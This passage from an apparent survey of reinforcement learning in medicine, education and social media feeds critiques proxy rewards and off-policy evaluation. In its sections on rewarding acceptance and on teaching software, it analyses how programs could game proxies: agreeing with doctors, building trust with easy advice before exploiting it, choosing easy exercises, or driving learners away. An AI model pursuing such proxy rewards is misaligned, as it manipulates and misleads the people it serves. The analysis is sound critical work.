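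ARMMAN's researchers went furthest in testing their proxy, by asking whether mothers who listened more also looked after themselves better. In a first survey, Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, found more listening but no firm difference in health knowledge or behaviour. A second trial with 34,453 mothers, which Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, describe, produced three headline gains:

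| Survey question | No call | Call | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking iron pills after the birth | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Still taking calcium pills after the birth | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Knows the baby's weight at birth | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

Verma and colleagues call all three results significant, but the p-value for iron is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 23 questions in the survey, about one would be expected to pass that threshold by chance even if the calls had no effect. None of the three results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of questions. They are encouraging, but they do not establish that more listening led to better health.

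### Who took part and whose data counted

Selection may have made the calls look more effective in the same survey than they were. The women in the call group had all answered the health worker's call, while the comparison group were women the algorithm would have chosen but nobody had called. Women who answer the phone may also be more likely to take their pills. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups on the Whittle index, which may not capture this difference. Interviewers then completed the survey with only 1,554 of the 3,024 women they tried to reach.

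PEARL's participants had chosen to join, already owned a Fitbit, and were 86 per cent women. The analysis included only those with at least seven days of 500 steps or more in each month. After this rule, withdrawals and the removal of ineligible people, 57 per cent of those enrolled remained (the paper misprints the figure as 68 per cent). The share was 55 per cent in the control group and 59 per cent in the RL group, so the groups compared were not quite the ones that randomisation had created. Lee and colleagues found that the data were not missing purely at random, and they repeated the analysis with estimates in place of the missing values.

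Long studies of habituation are especially prone to this problem, because people who tire of an app may also stop wearing the tracker. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from ten participants in the year-long HeartSteps II study, chosen partly because less than 40 per cent of their data were missing. The reactions of people who lost interest early would be most informative about the burden of the messages, but these people are the least likely to appear in such an analysis.

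## Treatment advice to clinicians

PEARL could send a message and count the steps that followed, but a program that recommends drug doses in intensive care usually learns from past records. Whether its advice would help depends on how patients would fare on the recommended doses and how doctors would respond to the advice.

### Learning doses from hospital records

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors for adults with sepsis. Doctors disagree about the right balance between the two, and their practice varies widely.

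Komorowski and colleagues built the system from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's records into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups using 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. Each group is a state.
2. They divided fluid doses into five levels, one of them zero, and did the same for vasopressors. The combinations give 25 possible actions.
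3. They counted how often each action in each state led to each of the other states, which gives the transition probabilities T.
4. They set a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

The value of giving dose a in state s is then

**Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s′) + γV(s′) ]**

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. R is any reward for reaching s′, and V is the value of being there and following the policy from then on. The software started with a random policy, calculated these values, switched to the best dose in each state, and repeated these steps until the doses stopped changing. In principle, the final policy can be better than any one doctor's practice, because it can combine one doctor's good decision on the first day with another's on the second.

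The learned policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. In a second set of records, covering 79,073 admissions at other American hospitals, patients were on vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30 per cent.

The action in this model is the dose itself, as if the software gave the drug. The model contains no doctor who might accept or reject the advice, so the software could not have learned to persuade one during training.

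### Estimating results without treating anyone

To estimate the new policy's results from the doctors' records, Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation. It corrects the records much as PEARL's developers did, but a course of treatment involves many decisions rather than one, so the corrections multiply:

**wᵢ = product over all steps of [ π_new(a | s) ÷ π_doctors(a | s) ]**

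**estimated value = Σ wᵢGᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ**

Here wᵢ is the weight of patient i, Gᵢ is that patient's total discounted reward, and each π is the probability that a policy chooses the dose the patient received. If the new policy always gave its preferred dose, any patient who received a different dose even once would have a weight of zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore assumed that the new policy would give its preferred dose 99 per cent of the time and one of the others 1 per cent of the time.

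Suppose that 1,024 patients each have ten treatment decisions, and that at each one the doctor has an even chance of choosing the new policy's preferred dose. A match multiplies the patient's weight by 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. If both policies divide the remaining probability among the other doses in the same proportions, a mismatch multiplies it by 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. On average, the weights would be:

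| Decisions that match | Patients | Weight of each | Share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 926 | 90.4% |
| 9 | 10 | 9.4 | 9.1% |
| 8 | 45 | 0.09 | 0.4% |
| 7 or fewer | 968 | Under 0.001 | About 0.01% |

One patient accounts for 90 per cent of the estimate. The others would average 60 points if 80 per cent of them survived, without discounting. The policy's estimated value would then be 96 if that one patient lived and −85 if she died.

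The problem gets worse when treatment is longer and the recommended doses are rarer. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to critics, reports an average of about 14 steps per patient and says that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended dose. In the other 237 states, 5 per cent or fewer had, so a single match there would multiply a patient's weight by about 20 or more.

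### Sicker patients and the doctors' score

In the second set of hospitals, the AI Clinician's policy had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy's estimate may be too high. A patient with the full 72 hours of records has 18 steps, so a survivor scores about 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3. In those hospitals 16.4 per cent of patients died, which would give an average of 56.6, close to the doctors' score. The policy's 84.5 is roughly what we would expect if nearly everyone survived. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed. It seems more likely that most of the weight in the estimate fell on patients who happened to survive.

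Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised a related objection in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* They found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' actual treatment. The 2019 reply accepts this result and explains that the estimate for the no-drug policy effectively counts only those who received no drugs, and these were the healthiest patients. It argues that the AI Clinician's score does not have the same flaw, because a policy biased in this way would mostly recommend no treatment, but the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

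That answers only part of the objection. The policy is derived from the transition model but scored on the weighted records, so it can recommend plenty of vasopressor and still get its score mainly from the less sick patients whose treatment happened to match it.

Confounding by severity can also distort the policy itself, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. Suppose the model puts 100 patients in the same state, but 20 of them look worse at the bedside in ways that nobody records. Doctors give those 20 a high dose, and 10 die. They give the other 80 a low dose, and 8 die. In the records, mortality is 50 per cent with the high dose and 10 per cent with the low one, so the software learns to recommend the low dose for everyone. If 14 of the 20 sicker patients would have died on the low dose, following this advice would raise deaths from 18 to 22.

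The same problem affects another common piece of evidence. Komorowski and colleagues found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a 2020 review, describes the same result in earlier work on sepsis. But doctors and software may agree most often about patients who are easy to treat and would do well anyway. The 2019 reply also points out that the comparison averages the differences over time, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

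The reply does concede that four-hour steps are coarse, that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and that the system may have learned some incorrect decisions. It describes the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Several of the team had also co-written guidelines for RL in healthcare with Omer Gottesman and others, which appeared in January 2019.

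### Later studies

Later studies have extended the approach to other drugs, but still mostly with past records. OVISS, an RL study by Kalimouttou and others published in *JAMA* in 2025, examined when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) classes both OVISS and the AI Clinician among studies that judged a program's advice retrospectively, without clinicians using it.

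The same is true of three other recent projects. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, which recommends insulin doses. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers steroids. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers fluids and vasopressors during surgery.

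| Study | Decision | Records | Estimated value, policy against clinicians | Patients treated on its advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desman and colleagues | Insulin each hour | 6,797 patients | −0.63 against −1.02 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steroids each day | 3,442 patients | 1.82 against 1.71 | None |
| Adiyeke and colleagues | Fluids and vasopressors every 15 minutes | 50,021 operations | Higher than clinicians | None |

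The first two results in the table come from hospitals whose records were not used in training. Both studies used fitted Q evaluation, which trains a second model to predict the total reward from following the new policy. This avoids multiplying weights, but the predictions may be wrong for doses that doctors rarely gave.

Desman and colleagues trained 200 versions of GLUCOSE and kept the one that scored best on an internal test set. It beat the clinicians by 1.29 points on that set, but by only 0.39 in the outside hospitals. Two senior intensive-care doctors then rated dosing plans for 20 past patients without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated GLUCOSE's plans at least as highly as those of human clinicians, which is useful evidence that the doses looked reasonable, although no patient received them.

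The steroid estimates are hard to reconcile with the stated rewards. Survival earns 1 and death −1, and 32.3 per cent of patients in the outside hospitals died, so the doctors' average score would be about 0.35. A second version of the reward adds at most 0.15 a day, for up to seven days, for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. The doctors' score should therefore be below about 1.4, but Zhang and colleagues estimate it at 1.71. They also left out patients with no record of steroid treatment, although their policy's main advice is to use steroids less.

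Adiyeke and colleagues limited the range of the weights so that a few operations would not dominate their estimates. This made the estimates more stable but also changed what the calculation estimates. Their policy matched 69 per cent of the doctors' vasopressor decisions, though many of these matches may be decisions to give none, since the median dose was zero. They dropped one alternative reward partly because higher scores under it were associated with more kidney injury, the outcome they were trying to prevent.

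Prospective evidence remains scarce. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor et al., 2023) mentions an ongoing prospective evaluation of the AI Clinician. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis et al., 2026) still describes most of the evidence on individualised fluid treatment as retrospective and useful mainly for generating hypotheses. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (Jia, Zhao et al., 2026) concludes that no RL policy for steroids in septic shock has been shown in prospective use to help doctors choose treatment.

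### How advice changes prescriptions

Even accurate advice helps only if doctors use it well. Nagendran and colleagues tested how advice influenced 86 intensive-care doctors, who each prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for 16 simulated patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had given, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most.

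The AI's recommendation changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the doses doctors chose without advice. The change was 85 ml when the recommendation came with an explanation, and 70 ml when doctors were shown other doctors' doses instead. Vasopressor doses changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with the AI's advice, explained or not, and by 0.04 with other doctors' doses. Only the changes with the AI's advice were statistically significant. These figures measure changes in either direction, so doctors did not necessarily all move towards the recommendation. The experiment had no agreed correct dose, so it could not show whether the changes would help patients.

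The explanations did little to increase the advice's influence on doctors. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also didn't predict how closely they followed the advice. A hospital that asked its doctors whether a program was influencing them could therefore get a misleading answer.

Following bad advice because a machine gave it is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output without checking it enough. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10 per cent of 50 general practitioners correctly rejected wrong AI advice about a skin condition. They also cite a study on psychiatric drugs in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations.

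Sivaraman and colleagues ran a larger experiment with advice that was often poor. Their program found the 100 most similar past cases and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, rather than using RL. Off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients scored the program 2.97 points above the doctors overall, but 2.98 points below them for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. That deficit was not statistically significant, but the drop in score compared with other patients was.

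They then gave 228 American critical-care physicians between four and six difficult cases each. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment. The physicians saw advice in one of three forms, with one case left unaided for comparison:

| Advice | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | n/a |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
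| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than the list of options to avoid. No form of advice was significantly better or worse than no advice, although the single recommendation came close to significance (p = 0.077).

Physicians relied on the advice, choosing the single recommended treatment in 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 8.0 per cent for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. When the advice was poor, though, many chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different level of vasopressor. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the advice prompted physicians to reconsider the case.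 Five physicians in the single-recommendation group wrote that it had made them think harder, which partly supports this explanation, but the analysis of neighbouring treatments was secondary to the main test.

Advice about which treatments to avoid had a clearer harmful effect. When this advice was poor, it warned against some of the best available treatments. Physicians chose the treatments it warned against in 4.1 per cent of cases, compared with 15.5 per cent without advice.

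### The joint policy of doctor and program

In symbols, the joint human–AI policy that Zhao describes is

**P(dose a | s) = Σ P(advice r | s) × P(doctor gives a | s, r)**

where s is the patient's condition and the sum runs over all the advice the program might give. Off-policy evaluation of the program alone assumes that the doctor always gives the recommended dose. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, that assumption would have predicted 31.8 per cent top-rated decisions for the single recommendation, when the physicians actually achieved 56.3 per cent. With doctors who reject good advice, the error would run the other way.

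The second term in the formula can change while the software stays the same. A new display may make doctors more or less trusting, and a run of false alarms may lead them to ignore the program. Doctors may also accept only part of the advice. Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians tended to accept the fluid plan but adjust the vasopressor. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), their earlier study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment advice, reports a similar pattern. A trial therefore has to measure both the treatment doctors give and patient outcomes, and its results may not carry over to a hospital where doctors use the program differently.

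### When advice becomes training data

Once doctors use a program, its advice affects how they treat patients, and therefore the records from which engineers will train the next version. The effect on treatment can be substantial. In a randomised trial cited by Adiyeke and colleagues, software that predicted falls in blood pressure led anaesthetists to act earlier, differently and more often.

This can narrow the choices available to the next model. As a safety measure, the AI Clinician's developers excluded any transition seen fewer than five times. Suppose that doctors treat 200 patients in some state and give 10 of them an alternative dose, and all 10 move to the same next state. If advice reduces those 10 patients to two, the next model will exclude the alternative, even if it was the better treatment.

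The new records can also make the advice look better than it is. When doctors follow a policy more often, off-policy evaluation has more matching decisions to use and gives a more stable estimate. But if doctors override the advice mainly when a patient looks unusually ill, more of the overridden cases will end in death. The next model may then predict that overriding the advice raises the risk of death. Recording what advice the doctor saw and what she had planned to do before seeing it would help researchers separate these effects, although it would not remove confounding by itself.

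The AI Clinician has no incentive to cause this feedback loop, because its reward ends with each patient's survival or death and its training data are fixed. The loop could still be harmful, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that clinical AI models can get worse as practice changes.

### Rewarding acceptance

A developer might want to reward a program when doctors accept its advice, because acceptance is known within minutes, while survival takes weeks to measure and depends on many things besides the advice. The AI Clinician and the steroid and surgical models use rewards that depend only on the patient's condition, so the evidence about the effects of rewarding acceptance is indirect.

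When a program is rewarded for recommendations that doctors accept, its simplest strategy would be to recommend whatever they already plan to do. If doctors accepted 95 per cent of recommendations that matched their plans and 40 per cent of better alternatives, the program would learn to agree with them. Its acceptance rate would be high, but it would not improve their decisions and might make them more confident in their mistakes.

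A program that could also choose how to present its advice might learn to use the most persuasive display. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians chose a listed treatment in 38.5 per cent of cases when they saw a list of options, and chose the recommended treatment in 26.8 per cent when they saw a single recommendation. A reward for acceptance would therefore favour the list, although physicians who saw it made fewer top-rated decisions (47.9 against 56.3 per cent, not a statistically significant difference). The program would also earn no reward when a doctor turned a poor recommendation into a better treatment.

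If the program maximized reward over a longer horizon, the doctor's trust would become a means to more reward. The program could build that trust by giving easy, agreeable advice at first, much as the adversary in the investment game repaid generously before it began to keep the money.

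## Teaching software that chooses the next step

Teaching software rewarded for every correct answer can increase its reward by choosing easy questions, just as a dosing program rewarded when doctors accept its advice can do so by giving advice they are likely to accept. Unlike the dosing program, teaching software is meant to change the person who uses it, so its designers have to decide which changes to reward.

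### The pupil's knowledge as a hidden state

When researchers treat the choice of the next exercise or hint as an RL problem, the state is what the pupil knows, which the software cannot observe. A pupil may guess a right answer or make a mistake on something she knows, so her answers are noisy evidence of her knowledge. Researchers call a problem with a hidden state a partially observable Markov decision process. Edward Sondik worked out how to plan in such problems in his 1971 dissertation, after his supervisor, Richard Smallwood, had studied teaching machines.

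One common approach is Bayesian knowledge tracing. The software keeps a probability p that the pupil has learned a skill and updates it after each answer. If she answers correctly, the new estimate is

**p′ = p(1 − s) ÷ [ p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g ]**

where s is the chance that she slips on a skill she has and g is the chance that she guesses correctly without it. The software then allows for a chance T that the exercise itself taught her the skill, which raises the estimate to p′ + (1 − p′)T. Suppose p starts at 0.5, g is 0.2, and s and T are both 0.1. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.84, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.20. A program that teaches for mastery keeps setting exercises on the skill until the estimate passes a threshold such as 0.95. The standard model assumes that pupils never forget.

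Designers can also base the reward on such an estimate. In *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the software chooses among 51 actions for a simulated student. It receives one point when the student's estimated proficiency on a problem first exceeds 0.85. It can receive this point only once per problem, so repeating what the student can already do brings no further reward. However, the software can receive the point even if the estimate is wrong.

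### Correct answers and test gains

Suppose a pupil can add whole numbers but hasn't learned to add fractions. She gets whole-number sums right 95 per cent of the time and learns nothing from them. She gets fraction sums right 20 per cent of the time by guessing, and would get 90 per cent right once she knew the method. Each fraction exercise has a 20 per cent chance of teaching her the method. The software sets ten exercises, and she takes a ten-question fractions test before and after them.

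| Exercises | Expected correct answers in practice | Expected gain on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten whole-number sums | 9.5 | 0 |
| Five of each | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Ten fraction sums | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The best policy is to set ten easy sums if the reward is correct answers, and ten fraction sums if it is test gain. Rewarding correct answers over a longer horizon would still favour easy sums, because even after learning the method she gets fraction sums right less often. The software also has no incentive to keep her ignorant, because the easy sums would earn 9.5 points whether or not she understood fractions.

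Real projects have used proxies with similar weaknesses. In 2000, Beck, Woolf and Beal trained a tutoring system to reduce the time pupils spent on each problem. It succeeded, but a system can also save time by choosing quicker activities that teach less. An RL tutor presented at an engineering-education conference in 2026 earned one point for each correct quiz answer, lost one for each step and got a bonus of 500 for mastery. It reached mastery in about 25 steps, compared with 37 under a simpler strategy, but chose quizzes more often than teaching or review. Its learning environment did not explicitly model forgetting, so it left out the benefit of review for long-term memory.

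Improvement in test scores is a better reward, but it can be measured only at the end of a course, so it is hard to tell which exercises produced it. Some researchers have found that policies trained on immediate rewards can teach better than policies trained on delayed ones. A test also covers only part of what pupils need to learn, and a test on the same day is a poor measure of what they will remember next month.

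### Experiments up to 2018

A review published in 2019 collected experiments, up to December 2018, that compared a learned teaching policy with another way of ordering the work. In 21 of them, at least one learned policy did significantly better than every alternative on some outcome, usually a final test or the time taken to reach mastery. Ten found no significant difference, four had mixed results, four found a benefit only for weaker students, and in one the alternative did better. The reviewers give the total as 41 in one place and 36 in another, and these categories add up to 40, but 21 is more than half of any of these totals.

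Success depended heavily on what the software had to choose. Learned policies won in 11 of 14 experiments with flashcard-style tasks, such as foreign vocabulary. Each word is roughly independent of the others, and psychologists have good models of how people forget. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson published an early success with German vocabulary. His reward was the number of words permanently learned, and his software always picked the word most likely to be permanently learned on the next showing. With this reward, looking only one step ahead worked well. Students taught this way did 108 per cent better than students who got words in random order, while students who chose their own words did 53 per cent better.

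Learned policies showed no clear advantage when topics depended on one another, as they do in school mathematics. A pupil's readiness for a new topic then depends on much of her earlier work, and estimating it takes a lot of data. The pupils in these experiments were also usually learning the same mathematics in class, which made the software's effect harder to detect. Across all kinds of task, only three of 15 classroom experiments found a significant overall advantage for RL, and four more found one only for weaker students.

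The choice of comparison also made RL look better. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit for at least some students, 17 (71 per cent) compared RL only with random ordering or other policies not known to work well. Among experiments that found no benefit, the share was 35 per cent. Beating random ordering shows that order matters, but an experienced teacher's plan might work as well as RL. In autumn 2018, for example, researchers tested a deep RL policy in a tutoring system against rules written by an expert and found no significant difference.

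Several policies that looked good with simulated students, based on a single model of learning, later failed in the classroom. The reviewers tried to avoid this by testing a policy for their own fractions tutor on several models, but it still did no better than the alternative with real pupils. They traced the failure partly to pupils who differed from those in the earlier data, and partly to a change in the order of the problems.

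### An online course that learned while it ran

In *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* (2020), Bassen, Balaji and colleagues let the software learn from the students it was teaching. Their linear algebra course for Amazon employees took up to 90 minutes and had 12 activities, including videos, written explanations, worked examples and questions. Learners took the same six-question test before and after the course.

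The state was a list of 30 numbers: the six scores from the first test, which of the 12 activities the learner had completed, and her result on each. The software did not try to estimate her knowledge of each skill. It chose the next activity or sent her to the final test, and over a completed course its rewards added up to

**1 + questions newly answered correctly − 0.2 × activities set**

Another activity was therefore worth setting only if it raised the expected number of correct answers by more than 0.2. The reward did not fall if the learner got a question right before the course and wrong afterwards.

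The software received one point as soon as it set each activity, but the formula subtracted these points and the penalty only when the learner took the final test. A learner who left after eight activities would have generated eight points, while one who finished could generate at most 6.8. If training treated unfinished courses as complete, this timing could reward the software for driving learners away. Bassen and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for losing learners in future versions.

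The RL group had 1,830 people, compared with 91 in a group that did all 12 activities in an order set by an instructional designer and 66 in a group that chose for themselves. The RL group improved more on the test than the fixed-order group (p < 0.05), and its dropout rate was not significantly different. Compared with people who chose for themselves, the RL group had similar gains and a lower dropout rate. People in the RL group also did fewer activities than those in either other group, which is less surprising because the reward penalised activities. Their average fell from about ten activities to about four as the software learned, while test gains held steady.

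These results are encouraging, but the comparison groups were small. Their sizes also fit poorly with the stated plan to assign 2.5 per cent of people to each, which would have put about 50 in each group. Test gains could be measured only for people who finished, and the self-directed group may have kept its more motivated members. Oddly, people who did all 12 activities learned less than people who did a few. Fatigue or a poor fixed order of activities might explain this.

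### Duolingo's reminders

Other software learns how to bring people back to their lessons. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Yancey and Settles, 2020) describes how the language-learning app Duolingo chooses its practice reminders. The algorithm receives a reward when a learner completes a lesson after getting a reminder.

A bandit is "sleeping" if some of its options are sometimes unavailable. For example, some Duolingo reminders make sense only on Mondays, or only for people who have bet on keeping up a streak of daily practice. People with long streaks tend to practise whichever reminder they get, so reminders written for them would look more effective than they are. *Hi, it's Duo*, a Duolingo blog post about the system, explains that to correct for this, engineers compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner.

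"Recovering" refers to message fatigue. Records of about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days confirmed that a message works best when it is new to the learner. An ordinary bandit would find the best message and keep repeating it. Duolingo instead lowers the score of a recently seen message, then lets it recover along the forgetting curve that the company uses for vocabulary. If the penalty halves over a fixed period, the rule has the form

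**score today = usual score − c × 2^(−d/h)**

where d is the number of days since the learner last saw the message, c is the initial penalty and h is the number of days in which the penalty halves. Suppose a message has a usual score of 5, c is 3 and h is 10. The day after the learner sees it, its score is 2.2, and it does not overtake a fresh message with a score of 4 until day 16. PEARL, the walking app, had no such penalty. However, Duolingo's rule reduces repetition only of particular messages, and the learner still gets a reminder each day.

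The algorithm increased Duolingo's daily users by 0.5 per cent and the retention of new users by 2 per cent, compared with what Yancey and Settles call a strong baseline. Both figures measure use rather than learning. The software receives the same reward whether someone does an easy lesson to keep up a daily streak or tackles new grammar.

As with PEARL, people write the messages, but Duolingo also tests new reminders on a small number of learners and permanently adds only the best performers. This adds a second stage of selection, like the outer loops that can reveal hidden incentives. A reminder that works by making learners feel guilty could pass both stages. Duolingo jokes that most people have probably felt a bit guilty after swiping a reminder away.

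### Help that replaces practice

A pupil can get more answers right because she has learned more or because she has had more help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) separated the two by giving pupils an AI tutor and then taking it away. The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. It consisted of four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

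One group practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of direct answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. The third group had only textbooks and notes.

| Group | Practice score, against textbooks only | Score after losing access, against textbooks only |
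|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Little or no harm |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. Neither version learned from pupils' results during the trial, so the harm came from the way the program gave help, not from RL on these pupils. GPT Tutor used both hints and teachers' input as safeguards, so the trial cannot show which did more to prevent the harm.

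However, the trial shows how using practice scores as a reward could go wrong. A system rewarded this way would pick GPT Base over textbooks, even though students who used GPT Base did worse on their own. If it could also choose GPT Tutor, it would pick that, which is a better choice. But this doesn't prove that practice scores are a safe reward, because a future version might raise them further by giving away more of each answer.

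Pupils can also mislead the software on purpose. They may "game the system" by guessing repeatedly, or by asking for hints until one gives the answer away. In the knowledge-tracing example, two copied answers would raise the estimate from 0.50 to 0.96, high enough for the software to move on from a skill the pupil may not have. An RL policy that relied on this estimate would also treat the skill as mastered when choosing her next exercise. Some tutors try to detect gaming and set extra exercises when they find it. Treating an answer given after a hint as weaker evidence would also help, but it would not catch answers copied from a friend.

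### Unequal gains

A policy can improve the average while helping only some students. Shen (2019), in *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, used RL to choose between giving students a problem to solve and showing them a worked example. One type of student learned significantly more with the RL policy than when the choice was random, while the others learned well under either policy. If the weaker students are the ones who benefit, as in four of the experiments in the 2019 review, the software may narrow the gap between them and their classmates.

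A different reward, such as the formula in the linear algebra course, could widen the gap between quick and slow learners. Suppose another activity would gain a quick learner 0.3 of a test question and a slow learner 0.15. Under that formula, the software should assign the activity to the quick learner and send the slow learner to the test, even if the slow learner knows less and needs more teaching. In practice, the policy that Bassen and colleagues trained gave more work to people who started with lower scores, about 0.6 of an extra activity for each question they had missed. But its average gains don't show whether it stopped too early for slow learners.

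Software that requires a pupil to master a skill before moving on avoids ending practice too early, but it can keep her practising a skill that its exercises are failing to teach her. Researchers call this "wheel-spinning" and have built detectors that could alert a teacher when it happens.

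## What social media feeds are trained to maximise

A test can measure how well teaching software works, but there is no agreed measure of whether a social media feed benefits its users. Companies instead use proxies such as viewing time, likes and return visits, and some use RL to increase them. The best public evidence about the rewards these companies use comes from papers by their own engineers, and Kuaishou's papers are unusually detailed.

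### Early systems at YouTube and Facebook

In 2019, Minmin Chen and others at Google described an RL recommender for YouTube that used a policy-gradient method. Such methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high rewards more likely in similar situations. A higher reward produces a larger adjustment. Because the system learned from records of earlier recommendations, it needed a correction like the one PEARL's developers used.

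The method also had to allow for users seeing several videos at once. If a policy makes six independent draws and gives one video a 0.5 chance in each, that video appears at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 per cent. Raising its chance in each draw would barely increase that probability, so training can concentrate on other videos.

SlateQ, which Eugene Ie and others at Google published in the same year, addresses the problem of planning ahead when each action is a whole list. There are more than 960 billion ways to choose six videos from 300. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, explain, SlateQ breaks the value of a list down into the values of its items:

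**value of list = Σ P(user picks item i from the list) × long-term value of item i**

This works if the user picks at most one item and only that item affects what happens next. The model therefore leaves out any effect of a headline that the user reads but doesn't click.

Facebook's Horizon, which Jason Gauci and others described in 2018, was an open-source platform for building reinforcement learning applications. Because it was a general tool, it does not show what any particular Facebook feed rewarded. All three publications are also too old to show what YouTube or Facebook uses now.

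### Bringing people back sooner

The Kuaishou system that Cai and colleagues describe tries to shorten the gaps between a user's visits. Raw gaps would be misleading, because some people open the app many times a day whatever it shows them. Cai and colleagues therefore train separate policies for more and less active users, and they score each gap against a prediction:

**score = actual gap ÷ predicted gap**

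A lower score is better, and the maximum is 3. If a user is expected to return after ten hours and she returns after eight, the score is 0.8.

This adjustment is meant to reduce noise, but it may also weaken the incentive to build habits. Once the system has learned to predict that she will return after eight hours, a return after eight hours scores 1 again. The system would then have been rewarded for speeding up her return, but would get no extra reward for keeping it at the new pace.

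The quicker reward for watch time and interactions adds the seconds watched to the number of interactions, so a like counts as much as one extra second of viewing.

Cai and colleagues compared the system with an automated search for good ranking weights. How often people opened the app rose slowly for 80 days, then sharply for 20, and settled 0.45 per cent above the comparison group. The number of daily users was 0.2 per cent higher. For an app with 400 million daily users, that would mean about 800,000 more people a day.

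### OneRec and predicted reactions

Most large feeds choose videos in stages, using some models to find candidates and others to narrow them down and rank them. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes Kuaishou's attempt to replace these stages with one model. The model represents each video by three codes and generates the codes of the videos to show next, much as a language model generates words.

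OneRec first learns to imitate the old system's recommendations. RL then trains it to satisfy a reward model, a separate model that predicts how a user will respond to a video. The reward model combines clicks, long views, likes and other responses into a single number, the P-Score. During training, OneRec generates 512 candidates for each user in a 1 per cent sample and compares them:

**advantage = (this video's P-Score − average P-Score) ÷ standard deviation**

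Training makes videos with a positive advantage more likely and videos with a negative advantage less likely. The horizon is a single video, because the P-Score predicts only the reaction to that video.

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week with 5 per cent of the traffic on its main app and on Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version. By itself, OneRec roughly matched the old system. Time spent rose by 0.01 per cent on the main app and 0.06 per cent on Lite, while likes, follows and comments fell by 1.6 to 2.9 per cent.

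The larger gains, of 0.54 and 1.24 per cent, came when the reward model also selected the best of OneRec's suggestions before users saw them. For someone who spends two hours a day in the app, a gain of 0.54 per cent is about 40 more seconds a day. Kuaishou then extended OneRec to about a quarter of requests.

These gains come from a new model and a selection step as well as RL. In a separate comparison, adding RL with the P-Score raised time spent in the main app by 0.26 per cent and in Lite by 0.22 per cent.

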